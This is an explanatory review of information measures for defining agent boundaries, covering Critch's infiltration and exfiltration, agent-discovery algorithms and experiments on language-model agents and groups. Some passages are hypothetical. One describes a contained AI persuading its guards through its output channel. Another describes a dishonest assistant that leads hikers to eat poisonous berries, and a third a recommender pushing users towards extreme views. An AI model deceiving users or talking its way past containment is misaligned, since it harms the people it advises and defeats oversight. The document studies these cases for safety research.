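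## Proposals to define AI boundaries with information measures

Some AI safety researchers want to write boundaries into rules, whereas biologists want to use them to count and compare individuals. An AI system can respect a person, a company or a country only if someone has specified where that individual ends and what counts as interference. A computable boundary might also help researchers find unlabelled agents, for example inside a large model.

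In *«Boundaries», Part 3a* (2022), the AI safety researcher Andrew Critch lists eight problems that a better notion of boundaries could help with. One is containment, or keeping an AI system from affecting the world except through permitted channels. Another is recognizing when a trained model has become an optimizer with its own objective. Critch also speculates that living systems tend to develop shared rules about boundaries, because different parties can agree on a boundary more easily than on one another's preferences.

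*«Boundaries/Membranes» and AI safety compilation* describes a plan by David Dalrymple (davidad). AI systems would have to satisfy verifiable safety criteria, including not violating people's natural boundaries, but would not need to value people for their own sake. The rule could prevent deaths from violence but probably not from cancer, which develops inside the boundary the AI must not cross. *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?* adds that people would need separate protection for things outside their boundaries, such as clean air and water.

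### Critch's directed Markov blankets

Critch divides the world into four parts. The viscera (V) are the inside of a living system, and the environment (E) is everything outside it. A two-part boundary separates them. The viscera mainly control its active part (Act), and the environment mainly controls its passive part (Pas). For a person, these correspond roughly to actions and perceptions. The boundary is a "directed" Markov blanket because influence should leave through the active part and enter through the passive part.

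Real boundaries leak, so Critch measures the leakage in each direction:

infiltration = I(V_n+1, Act_n+1; E_n | V_n, Act_n, Pas_n)

exfiltration = I(Pas_n+1, E_n+1; V_n | Act_n, Pas_n, E_n)

An analyst computes each quantity at every time step and then takes, for example, the average or the maximum. If the result is zero for both quantities, the boundary is perfect.

Infiltration closely resembles environmental determination. If the system S consists of the viscera and both parts of the boundary, the two measures compare as follows:

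| | Infiltration | nC |
|---|---|---|
| What the analyst predicts | Next viscera and active boundary | Next viscera and both parts of the boundary |
| What the analyst already knows | Present viscera and both parts of the boundary | The same |
| What might improve the prediction | Present environment | The same |

The only difference is that nC also includes the next state of the passive boundary. By the chain rule,

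nC = infiltration + I(Pas_n+1; E_n | V_n+1, Act_n+1, V_n, Act_n, Pas_n)

The added term is new information that has reached the senses but not yet the viscera. Suppose the environment is a fresh coin toss at each step, a sensor copies it, and the viscera copy the sensor one step later. The sensor brings in 1 bit per step, so nC is 1 bit, but infiltration is zero. If a wire instead carries the coin's value straight to the viscera, nC and infiltration are both 1 bit. Perception therefore violates informational closure, while Critch's definition counts only influence that bypasses the senses.

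Exfiltration is the corresponding measure for outward influence. If a scanner reads one bit of a person's thoughts that the person's actions do not reveal, exfiltration is 1 bit. For an AI system in a sealed environment, it would measure influence that bypasses the output channel. It would not detect a system that persuades its guards through that channel.

A living system must also make decisions that keep it going. Critch represents this with a decision rule that predicts the next viscera and actions from the present viscera, actions and perceptions. The rule must continue to describe what the system does, but it doesn't have to be a good way to make decisions. Critch notes that a rule can be perfectly accurate only if infiltration is zero. More generally, if the analyst measures error as the average number of extra bits of surprise (the Kullback–Leibler divergence), infiltration equals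 the error of the best possible rule.

### Boundaries that move

Abram Demski, an AI alignment researcher, argued that agent boundaries cannot be Markov blankets, and credited the argument to Sam Eisenstat. A Markov blanket is a fixed set of variables in a causal diagram. Suppose the diagram has one variable for each place at each time, and a worm moves left or right depending on where a sound comes from. A set that includes only the left-hand place will contain bare soil if the worm goes right, and a set that includes both places will always contain some soil. No fixed set contains all of the worm and only the worm whichever way it goes, although one would exist if the worm always followed the same path.

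An analyst could use variables that follow the worm, but this assumes someone has already found the worm. The usual reply is that a blanket can consist of derived quantities, such as the temperature of the worm's skin, wherever the skin is. Critch allows this because the four parts need not be separate regions of space. *Criticism of Markov blankets as «boundaries» from Abram Demski* reports that three other alignment researchers disagreed with the criticism and that Demski no longer endorses it.

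The reply shows that a suitable blanket can exist but doesn't help an analyst find one. It also makes inputs and outputs harder to define, because an experimenter may have no clear way to set a derived variable without changing others. In Beck and Ramstead's partial solution, an element's chance of changing its label depends on the state of the boundary, so the boundary's path can respond to events.

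### Why low leakage does not show separation

Like nC, infiltration measures prediction, so it can miss a direct influence. It would be zero for the detector that copies an alternating lamp, even if a wire carried the lamp's colour straight to the detector's viscera.

Leakage also depends on which histories the analyst includes. A glider in an otherwise empty Game of Life leaks almost nothing, but so do many arbitrary divisions of such a simple world. To show that the glider has a real boundary, the analyst needs histories in which other patterns run into it. But if every arrangement of the neighbouring cells is equally likely, the glider hardly ever survives and no longer seems to have much of a boundary.

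Critch's four parts together describe the whole world, so they leave out no common cause. The definition also includes a rule for how the world changes, which an analyst could use to calculate the effect of any intervention. But Critch's formulas do not use the rule this way, and nobody has a complete description of a real person or AI system. A more practical approach is to decide which disturbances could plausibly occur, such as a sensor failure or a misleading message, and test the boundary against each.

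A low-leakage region is also not necessarily an agent. *Understanding Agency through Markov Blankets* gives the example of a rock, which has a fairly clear boundary. Critch excludes rocks by requiring decisions that perpetuate the system. However, the rule "stay as you are" describes a rock very well, so the analyst has to decide in advance which rules count as decision-making.

### Two messages with the same number of bits

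Leakage also doesn't measure harm. Suppose a hiker finds a red berry and a blue berry, one of them poisonous, and asks an AI assistant which is safe. Each is equally likely to be the safe one. An honest assistant always names the safe berry, a dishonest one always names the poisonous berry, and the hiker eats whichever one the assistant names.

| | Honest assistant | Dishonest assistant |
|---|---|---|
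| Information in the message about which berry is safe | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| nC when the message reaches the hiker's senses | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Infiltration when the hiker acts on the message | 0 | 0 |
| Infiltration if an implant sets the hiker's choice directly | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Hikers poisoned | None | All |

The numbers match because swapping the labels of the outcomes doesn't change mutual information. If each assistant followed its policy only 90% of the time, each message would carry 0.53 bits. The poisoning would not reveal the difference either. If every hiker who asks the dishonest assistant dies, the outcome doesn't vary, so it carries no information.

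The implant does differ from the spoken message, since it bypasses the hiker's senses. Infiltration can therefore distinguish between routes of influence, which could be useful for a rule against tampering with people's brains, but not between advice and deception when both are spoken. *Agent membranes/boundaries and formalizing “safety”* interprets low infiltration as a sign that nothing has pierced the boundary, so by this measure the deceived hiker's boundary is intact.

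The decision rule may help identify death as damage, because a dead hiker no longer chooses berries and a rule that describes only living hikers would stop fitting. But a more flexible rule could specify that dead hikers do nothing, and it would still fit perfectly. To recognize death as damage, the analyst must therefore specify which kinds of functioning the boundary is supposed to protect.

Conversely, some boundary crossings do no harm. Critch describes two paramecia, which are single-celled organisms, opening their boundaries to exchange DNA. The exchange isn't a violation if each one's own decision rule leads it to open. The same principle would permit surgery with consent. It would be harder to apply to the hiker, who also chose to follow the advice. If an AI system ran all food production and then stopped, people would starve, also without the system having to bypass anyone's senses.

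### Finding agents by changing the consequences

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) identifies agents through interventions instead of leakage. It defines agents roughly as systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions had different effects. A rock that happens to fit a pipe stops the water, but it isn't an agent under this definition because it wouldn't adapt if the pipe were wider.

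Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. The mouse chooses left or right, but the floor is icy, and it slides the wrong way a quarter of the time. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. If the mouse chooses right, its chance of reaching the cheese is

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

If the mouse chooses left, the chance is 0.30. An experimenter then moves the cheese so that it is usually on the left, and repeats the trial until the mouse has had time to learn. A mouse that wants cheese will switch to the left.

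Kenton and colleagues represent this with two kinds of variable. Ordinary variables describe what happens in a single trial, such as where the mouse ends up. "Mechanism" variables describe the rules that hold across trials, such as how slippery the ice is or how the mouse chooses. For each pair of mechanisms, their algorithm changes one, holds all mechanisms outside the pair fixed, and records whether the other changes.

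Two further tests identify decisions and goals. A mouse that chooses for the consequences should stop adapting to changes in the cheese's location if its choice no longer affects where it goes. It should stop adapting to changes in the ice if its position no longer affects whether it gets the cheese. The mouse's position is therefore only a means to its goal, the cheese.

This method can find an agent even when the individuality scores are zero. A mouse that always goes right has a choice with no entropy, so the choice scores zero on A*, A and nC, but the experiment still identifies it as a decision. In the berry example, an experimenter could arrange for the hiker to eat whichever berry the assistant does *not* name, and give the assistant time to learn this. An assistant that aims to poison people would start naming the safe berry, while one that has its labels reversed would keep naming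 the poisonous one, and the hiker would survive. The experimenter could then identify the assistant's aim, though someone would still have to judge whether that aim is acceptable.

Kenton and colleagues also apply the method to a recommender system that might push users towards extreme views because their clicks are easier to predict. An earlier proposal was to reward the system for clicks predicted by a model of the user instead of actual clicks. Kenton and colleagues show that this may not remove the incentive to push users, because if developers train the user model on past behaviour, a change in how recommendations influence people also changes what the system learns to recommend. This test suits a rule about respecting people better than a count of bits does, because it separates deliberate influence from side effects.

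The method provably recovers the correct diagram of agents, decisions and goals under five assumptions. Two of these are that agents respond optimally to every change and that the experimenter can impose any relationship between a variable and its direct causes. These are strong requirements for people and institutions, though interventions are much easier in software.

The result also depends on what the analyst includes in the system. A thermostat would not adapt if the heater began to cool the room, so it isn't an agent, but the thermostat together with its designers is. Similarly, Kenton and colleagues generally count a training process as an agent but not the fixed policy it produces. A language model complicates this distinction because it can read about a change and adapt while its weights stay fixed. Whether it counts as an agent depends on whether the analyst treats this reading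 as part of the process that sets its policy.

The algorithm's boundaries between agents are also uncertain. In a common training method, one component chooses actions and another evaluates them. The algorithm finds two agents in a detailed model of this method but only one in a coarser model. If a person and a robot share a goal, the algorithm wrongly assigns all their decisions to a single agent. This is a serious failure if an AI assistant is supposed to respect the boundary of the person it helps. The algorithm also doesn't avoid the problem of moving agents, because it takes the variables as given.

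### Separating an optimizer from what it optimizes

Alex Flint defines an optimizing system as a part of the universe that moves predictably towards a small set of target states. A robot that tidies a room fits this definition if the system includes the room. Kenton and colleagues point out that the definition does not specify which part of the system is the agent.

David Cato suggests using the individuality scores to answer this. In a space that contains a robot and a vase, the current state of the robot's atoms predicts much of their next state, while the other atoms predict little of it. The robot therefore stands out as an individual. A tree is also an optimizing system, but Cato argues that no subset of its atoms reaches the target alone. He proposes a second kind of individuality, measured by synergistic information, for things so closely coupled to their surroundings that neither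 alone predicts what happens next.

The suggestion is an informal comment without calculations, and the scores would not reliably pick out the robot. The position of a vase that stays where someone puts it also predicts its future position, and the state of an optimizer that responds quickly may not predict its own future. Suppose something knocks the vase to one of eight equally likely places at every step, and the robot's arm moves to wherever the vase was one step earlier. The arm's next position depends entirely on the vase, so both of the arm's individuality scores are zero and its nC is 3 bits. The scores might help to divide a system into candidate parts, but an analyst would still need an intervention, such as moving the target, to find out which part is optimizing.

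### What researchers have implemented

Critch's post contains definitions but no experiments. A neural network could in principle learn the four parts by translating the world's state into them and back while minimizing leakage. Its results would depend on the histories in the training data. Kenton and colleagues provide explicit algorithms and work through small models, including the mouse. Beck and Ramstead's 2025 algorithm runs on data, but they did not test it on AI systems.

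Gunnar Zarncke's *Unsupervised Agent Discovery*, from December 2025, comes closest to implementing the safety proposals. Zarncke knew of no earlier program that used Markov blankets to find agents. His program looks for agents in unlabelled time series. It discards inactive variables, groups the rest by mutual information, and tests whether each group has a blanket, allowing a little leakage. If the tests fail, it tries again with fewer groups. Finally, it sorts each group's variables into inputs, outputs and internal states.

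Zarncke tested the method on simulated agents with simple control rules in a shared environment. The program merged agents that interacted or shared resources. It also tended to misclassify variables that rarely changed, so Zarncke altered the simulated agents to make such variables less common. Zarncke states that the method cannot yet find agents in real-world data.

Unlike Critch's test, the blanket test checks whether the next internal state and the next environment are independent, given the present internal state and boundary. This can miss a leak that infiltration would detect. If a wire carries a coin's value to the inside and the coin is then tossed again, the next internal state matches the old toss and is independent of the new one. The blanket test therefore finds no leakage, although infiltration is 1 bit.

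Zarncke also proposes ways to identify an agent's memory, infer its goals and detect whether one agent models another, but has not implemented them. The Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that supports research on emerging technologies, lists the project for 2026. The project's aims include giving regulators a way to detect agents without relying on what designers say about them.

An overlooked common cause could lead the program to draw the wrong boundaries. Zarncke is especially concerned about agents built on language models, which may run on several computers and depend on human operators. The program can also mistake identical agents for one, as it did with several separate solar panels that responded to sunlight in exactly the same way. Shading one panel would show that they are separate, but the program works only from recorded data.

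## Applying the measures to language-model agents and groups

An analyst with full access to an AI agent can copy, edit and rerun it instead of relying on recorded data, but must still decide what the agent consists of. An agent built on a language model has weights, which are numbers set during training that normally stay fixed while it runs, and a context window, which is the text it can currently read, including the conversation so far. It may also have memory files that keep notes between sessions, tools for searching or running code, and sub-agents, which are additional model runs it starts for parts of a task.

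### Weights and memory

Suppose an agent's memory file holds one of eight equally common notes about its user, and the agent runs on one of four equally common models. Neither the note nor the model changes from one session to the next. The organismal scores then depend on which agents the analyst pools:

| Ensemble | A* of the weights | A* of the memory file | A* of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many users of one model | 0 | 3 | 3 |
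| Four models with identical files | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Four models, each with all eight notes | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| One agent followed over time | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Every agent in a deployment has the same weights, so the weights add nothing to the scores. An analyst who studied only one deployment would therefore locate the individual in the memory file, while one who compared new agents on different models would locate it in the weights.

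The weights matter even when the score is zero, because they determine φ, the probabilities of the agent's next state. Data from a single deployment cannot show what would happen if someone replaced the weights.

Philosophers have encountered the same problem. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) reports David Chalmers's objection that a model does not change during a conversation, whereas a running instance does. Hardware is no better a candidate, because one chip can process many conversations at once, and successive messages in one conversation can go to servers in different states. Measuring a fixed set of hardware variables therefore does not track a conversation, much as measuring a fixed set of grid cells does not track a moving glider.

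Beckmann and Butlin favour the "virtual instance", the model as it runs in one conversation, over these candidates. They argue that the model's attention mechanism carries forward far more than the transcript does. In Llama 3 70B, the prediction made at token 101 draws on 64,000 links to earlier positions, each carrying 128 numbers. The individuality scores cannot capture this difference, because if the weights are fixed, anyone can recompute those numbers from the text, apart from rounding errors, so they add no information to it.

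### A lag longer than the context

The context window creates a separate problem. Until it fills up, the software only adds text to it, so the next context contains all of the present one. A* then equals the entropy of the present context, which is its highest possible value, and any log file would also reach the maximum.

The test is more demanding when the lag spans a point where the software clears the context. The context alone then scores zero, and only what the agent saved in its memory file survives. If the analyst counts that file as environment, the agent resembles the person with no memory who relies on a notebook. The analyst also has to decide whether tools count as part of the agent. A calculator adds nothing to the score because it holds no state between uses, but a database that the agent writes to can preserve its plans.

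The colonial score has the opposite problem. The provider's log usually holds a copy of the conversation, and if the environment includes that log, A is zero, as it was for the permanent bit with a perfect copy. An engineer can resolve this by editing the agent's context without changing the log.

*Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents* (2026) draws the boundary of a persistent agent around its identity, memory and executable body, and treats the model and the software around it as replaceable. This boundary fits the scores within one deployment, but experiments would have to test whether the agent behaves the same after a change of model.

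### Swapping the parts

In *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents*, Alisch, Murthy and colleagues (2026) placed 50 agents in a simulated social world with a public feed, private messages and group workspaces. The agents all ran on the same model weights but had different text, which consisted of a fixed persona (a written description of a character) and a memory that each agent wrote itself. At set times, the researchers copied the agents and tested the copies outside the world to avoid disturbing the run.

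They then gave some copies another agent's persona or memories. Across 20 pairs, each swap moved the recipient's behaviour about 60% of the way towards the donor's, and swapping memories had a slightly larger effect. The two effects add up to more than 100%, probably because an agent writes its memories in character, so they contain some of the same information as its persona.

Choi, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *New Model, Old Habits*, did the reverse. Their agents worked through linked tasks, such as buying products that had to be compatible, and partway through a second model took over with the first one's full history. For habits such as the length of search queries, they calculated

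shift = (recipient with inherited history − recipient alone) / (source alone − recipient alone)

A shift of 0 means that the recipient kept its own habit, and 1 means that it matched the source. When a large Qwen model inherited a smaller one's shopping history, it mentioned budgets and checking almost as rarely as the smaller model did. The small model likewise picked up good habits from the large one's history. Summarizing the history first weakened the transfer, but when the small model took over from the large one, summarizing also cut the share of later tasks completed from 28.6% to 14.7%.

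Text had less effect in an experiment by Kang, Hsu and colleagues (2026), reported in *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition*. They gave three models the same persona and the same three short memories of resisting pressure, then pressed them to break rules in 12 regulated fields. Reloading a model with the same persona and memories changed its compliance by at most 0.8 percentage points, which served as the baseline. Replacing one model with another changed compliance by 3.3 points for one pair, 2.5 for another and 0.7 for the last, which was within the baseline. The persona and memories raised compliance by 5.8 points in one model and had no clear effect in the other two. Three memories written by researchers may give a model less to imitate than a long record of a predecessor's work.

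Kang and colleagues conclude that identity can survive a change of model for some pairs but not others. However, similar average rates of rule-breaking are weak evidence that it survived. Two models that each break the rules 6% of the time may do so in different situations, which would make them easy to tell apart. The agents' stated commitment to the rules does not help either, because it was strong for every model in every run.

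### Copies and shared memory

Companies often run many copies of one model at once. Suppose two copies each have one of the eight notes, and the notes never change:

| Arrangement | A* of each copy | A* of the pair | Pair minus sum | Does editing one copy's note change the other's? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model, independent notes | 3 | 6 | 0 | No |
| Either copy's model is one of four, the same for both; independent notes | 5 | 8 | −2 | No |
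| One model, separate files with the same note | 3 | 3 | −3 | No |
| One model, one shared file | 3 | 3 | −3 | Yes |

Pooling four models makes the copies look related, although neither affects the other. The scores are the same whether the copies share a file or have separate files with the same note. As with the exact copies in *Individuality from information and intervention*, only editing a file can distinguish the two cases. Agents that share a file may therefore form a single individual with respect to its contents, but they remain separate in what each keeps in its own context.

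### A guessing game for ten agents

Agents may also coordinate without sharing a file. Riedl (*Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, 2025) tested this with groups of ten GPT-4.1 agents. In each round, every agent proposes a whole number from 0 to 50, and the ten numbers must add up to a hidden target. The agents cannot see one another's guesses and do not know how many others there are. They learn only whether the total was too high or too low. If they all react the same way, the total swings back and forth past the target, so they need to take different roles.

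Riedl ran 200 groups in each of three conditions. "Plain" groups received only the instructions for the game. "Persona" groups also received a character for each agent. "Theory of mind" groups received characters and an instruction to consider what the others might guess.

One test uses the group's error V, which is the total minus the target, and each agent's guess X_k relative to an equal share of the target:

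I(V_n+1; V_n) − Σ I(V_n+1; X_k,n)

The first term is the organismal score of a one-variable summary of the group, and subtracting the sum removes what each agent predicts alone. Another test measures synergy, the information about two agents' joint next guesses that only the two together provide. A third measures how well three agents together predict the group's next error. Riedl compared the results with those from shuffled records and, in some tests, with those from groups of simple agents that follow the feedback mechanically.

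| Result | Plain | Persona | Theory of mind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group error predicts itself better than the agents' separate contributions do | p = 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁶ | p = 6.6 × 10⁻⁷ | p = 0.02 |
| Three agents predict the next group error | p = 0.97 | p = 0.85 | p = 3.5 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
| Share of groups with significant synergy between pairs | 37% | 44% | 18% |
| Pair synergy with guesses in three categories, after removing linear trends | p = 0.0004 | p = 3.2 × 10⁻⁶ | p = 0.99 |
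| The same, after removing the behaviour of the simple agents | p = 0.999 | p = 0.90 | p = 0.025 |

Riedl concludes that all the groups have some capacity for synergy, but that only the theory-of-mind prompt turns them into goal-directed units. The strongest support is that three agents together predicted the group error. But they predicted it no better than the best pair among them, so the agents seem to have aligned with the total instead of forming more complex combinations.

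The evidence from pair synergy is less secure, because the finding appears under one correction and disappears under another. Riedl prefers the comparison with the simple agents, which is reasonable because it removes patterns that arise when everyone follows the same feedback, but the finding still needs to be replicated. Success rates did not differ significantly between the conditions. Groups did better when synergy and redundancy were both high (p = 0.014 for the interaction), but neither predicted success alone.

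The test based on group error can also give a positive score to agents that never interact. If the group variable is the sum of two independent own-memory units, the sum provides 0.60 bits of information about its own next value, and each unit provides 0.24 bits about that same value. Subtracting both units' contributions gives a score of 0.13 bits when calculated before rounding. Riedl's median scores were similar, between 0.07 and 0.19 bits depending on the correction. To rule out the possibility that such scores arise without interaction, the null model must preserve each agent's own persistence, which shuffling the rounds does not fully do.

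In all three conditions, the prompts also gave every agent the same instructions to start with binary search, guessing the midpoint of the remaining range, and to rely on the group feedback. Shared instructions and feedback can align agents just as one persistent driver aligns two followers.

Riedl and Rosas (2026) argue in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* that cloned parts can provide only redundant information. This must refer to clones in the same state. The plain groups were ten copies of one model with the same instructions, but random sampling gave them different guesses and therefore different histories, which left room for synergy.

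Larger groups are not necessarily more unified. *Lexical Persistence Without Semantic Entrenchment in AI Agent Communities* (2026) compares 4,020 agents on MoltBook, a social network for AI agents, with 15,188 accounts on the bulletin board PTT. On both platforms, differences between accounts made up 47% of the variance in a measure of meaning, but each MoltBook agent's output varied almost six times as much over time as a PTT account's. For MoltBook as a whole, the measure had almost no correlation from one period to the next, so the Gaussian formula gives the platform an organismal score near zero on that variable.

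### Bi-predictability

Another measure treats an agent and its surroundings as a single loop. Hafez, Nazeri and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of Agency and Intelligence*, define bi-predictability as

P = I(state, action; next state) / [H(state) + H(action) + H(next state)]

P cannot exceed 0.5, because two things cannot share more information than the smaller of them contains. An untouched coin, which takes no actions, scores 0.5, and the own-memory unit scores 0.24. Hafez and colleagues measured about 0.48 for a simulated double pendulum and 0.33 for a trained agent controlling a simulated running robot. When they disturbed the robot in 168 trials, P and related measures detected 89% of the disturbances, compared with 44% for a monitor that tracked only the agent's reward.

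They state that P must fall below 0.5 once a system can act. But if the state and a freely chosen action are each one fair bit, and the next state records both, P is 2/(1 + 1 + 2) = 0.5. The strict limit holds only because their definition of agency also requires the uncertainty about outcomes given causes to differ from the uncertainty about causes given outcomes, which excludes this case.

For conversations, they had a small Llama model talk to Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini for 4,574 turns, under 34 combinations of test, partner and settings. The state was the conversation so far, the action was Llama's reply, and the next state was the partner's next prompt. They inserted contradictions, changes of topic and irrelevant remarks, and their measures detected these in all nine trials.

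The calculation uses only token frequencies, so it cannot distinguish "in the box, not the drawer" from "in the drawer, not the box". P correlated with a measure of textual similarity in 29 of the 34 combinations, but with another model's ratings of meaning in only 15. P could serve as an alarm that takes little compute and detects when a conversation has gone off course. It does not help draw a boundary, because it has no term for what the agent adds once the environment is known.

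### What is easier and harder than in biology

Researchers can restart a group of language-model agents from the same moment, which biologists can rarely do with a colony. Alisch and colleagues ran their world ten times from identical starting conditions and found that 32 of 37 overall measures were stable. Some pairs of agents became lasting partners in several runs, more often than chance or sociability would explain. A single run could not have revealed this pattern, which held only for the main combination of model, personas and platforms. Exact replay also requires control over the random sampling, which customers of a commercial service may not have.

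Researchers can also apply these measures inside a single model. *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning* (2026) measures synergy between pairs of attention heads, the components that move information between positions in the text. According to Riedl and Rosas, synergy was concentrated in the middle layers, and disabling synergistic heads damaged performance on complex tasks more than disabling redundant ones.

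The main difficulty is that text has too many possible states to count. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ different texts of 1,000 tokens. Goodall, Luppi and Mediano (2026), in *Information Dynamics of Language Communication*, use a language model as the estimator. They calculate how well it predicts a speaker's next words with and without another speaker's earlier messages. The difference corresponds to nC. In 300 conversations about donating to charity, the flow averaged 1.70 bits per token from persuader to listener and 0.05 from listener to persuader. An analyst could hide an agent's own memory in the same way to estimate its colonial score, although the estimate would depend on the model used.

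Group membership is also unstable. A sub-agent may start and finish between two measurements, and an operator can replace a team member's model overnight, so a list of variables fixed at the start would soon be out of date.

### A protocol for a team of agents

Riedl and Rosas advise researchers to justify their choice of parts, target and timescale, to randomize the supposed cause, and to compare the result with a suitable null model. The protocol below applies this advice to five coding agents that may or may not act as one unit.

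1. **Variables.** Choose four equally good plans for the same program, so that the agents have no reason to correct one into another. Record which plan each agent's latest work follows. Count the user, the automatic tests and the logs as environment.
2. **Lag.** Wait until the software has cleared every agent's context at least once. Repeat the test with a lag twice as long.
3. **Interventions.** Divide the team into two groups, write a randomly chosen plan into one group's private notes, and measure how many bits about that plan appear in the other group's work. Do this in both directions for all 15 possible divisions. With 200 runs each, this takes 6,000 runs from the same saved starting point. In further runs, replace one agent with a fresh copy partway through and check whether the plan survives.
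4. **Null model.** Keep the same models, prompts and tests, but replace every message or shared file that crosses the division with one from an unrelated run. With four plans and 200 runs, sampling error alone should give about 0.03 bits. Anything well above that means that information is getting through by a route the analyst has overlooked.

The team passes if information about the plan crosses every division in both directions, at a level clearly above the null model, and if the plan survives the replacement of any one member. One-way flow across any division counts against the claim. For example, if four agents adopt whatever plan the fifth holds, but their notes never change the fifth agent's work, the team is a leader with followers, even if it performs well.
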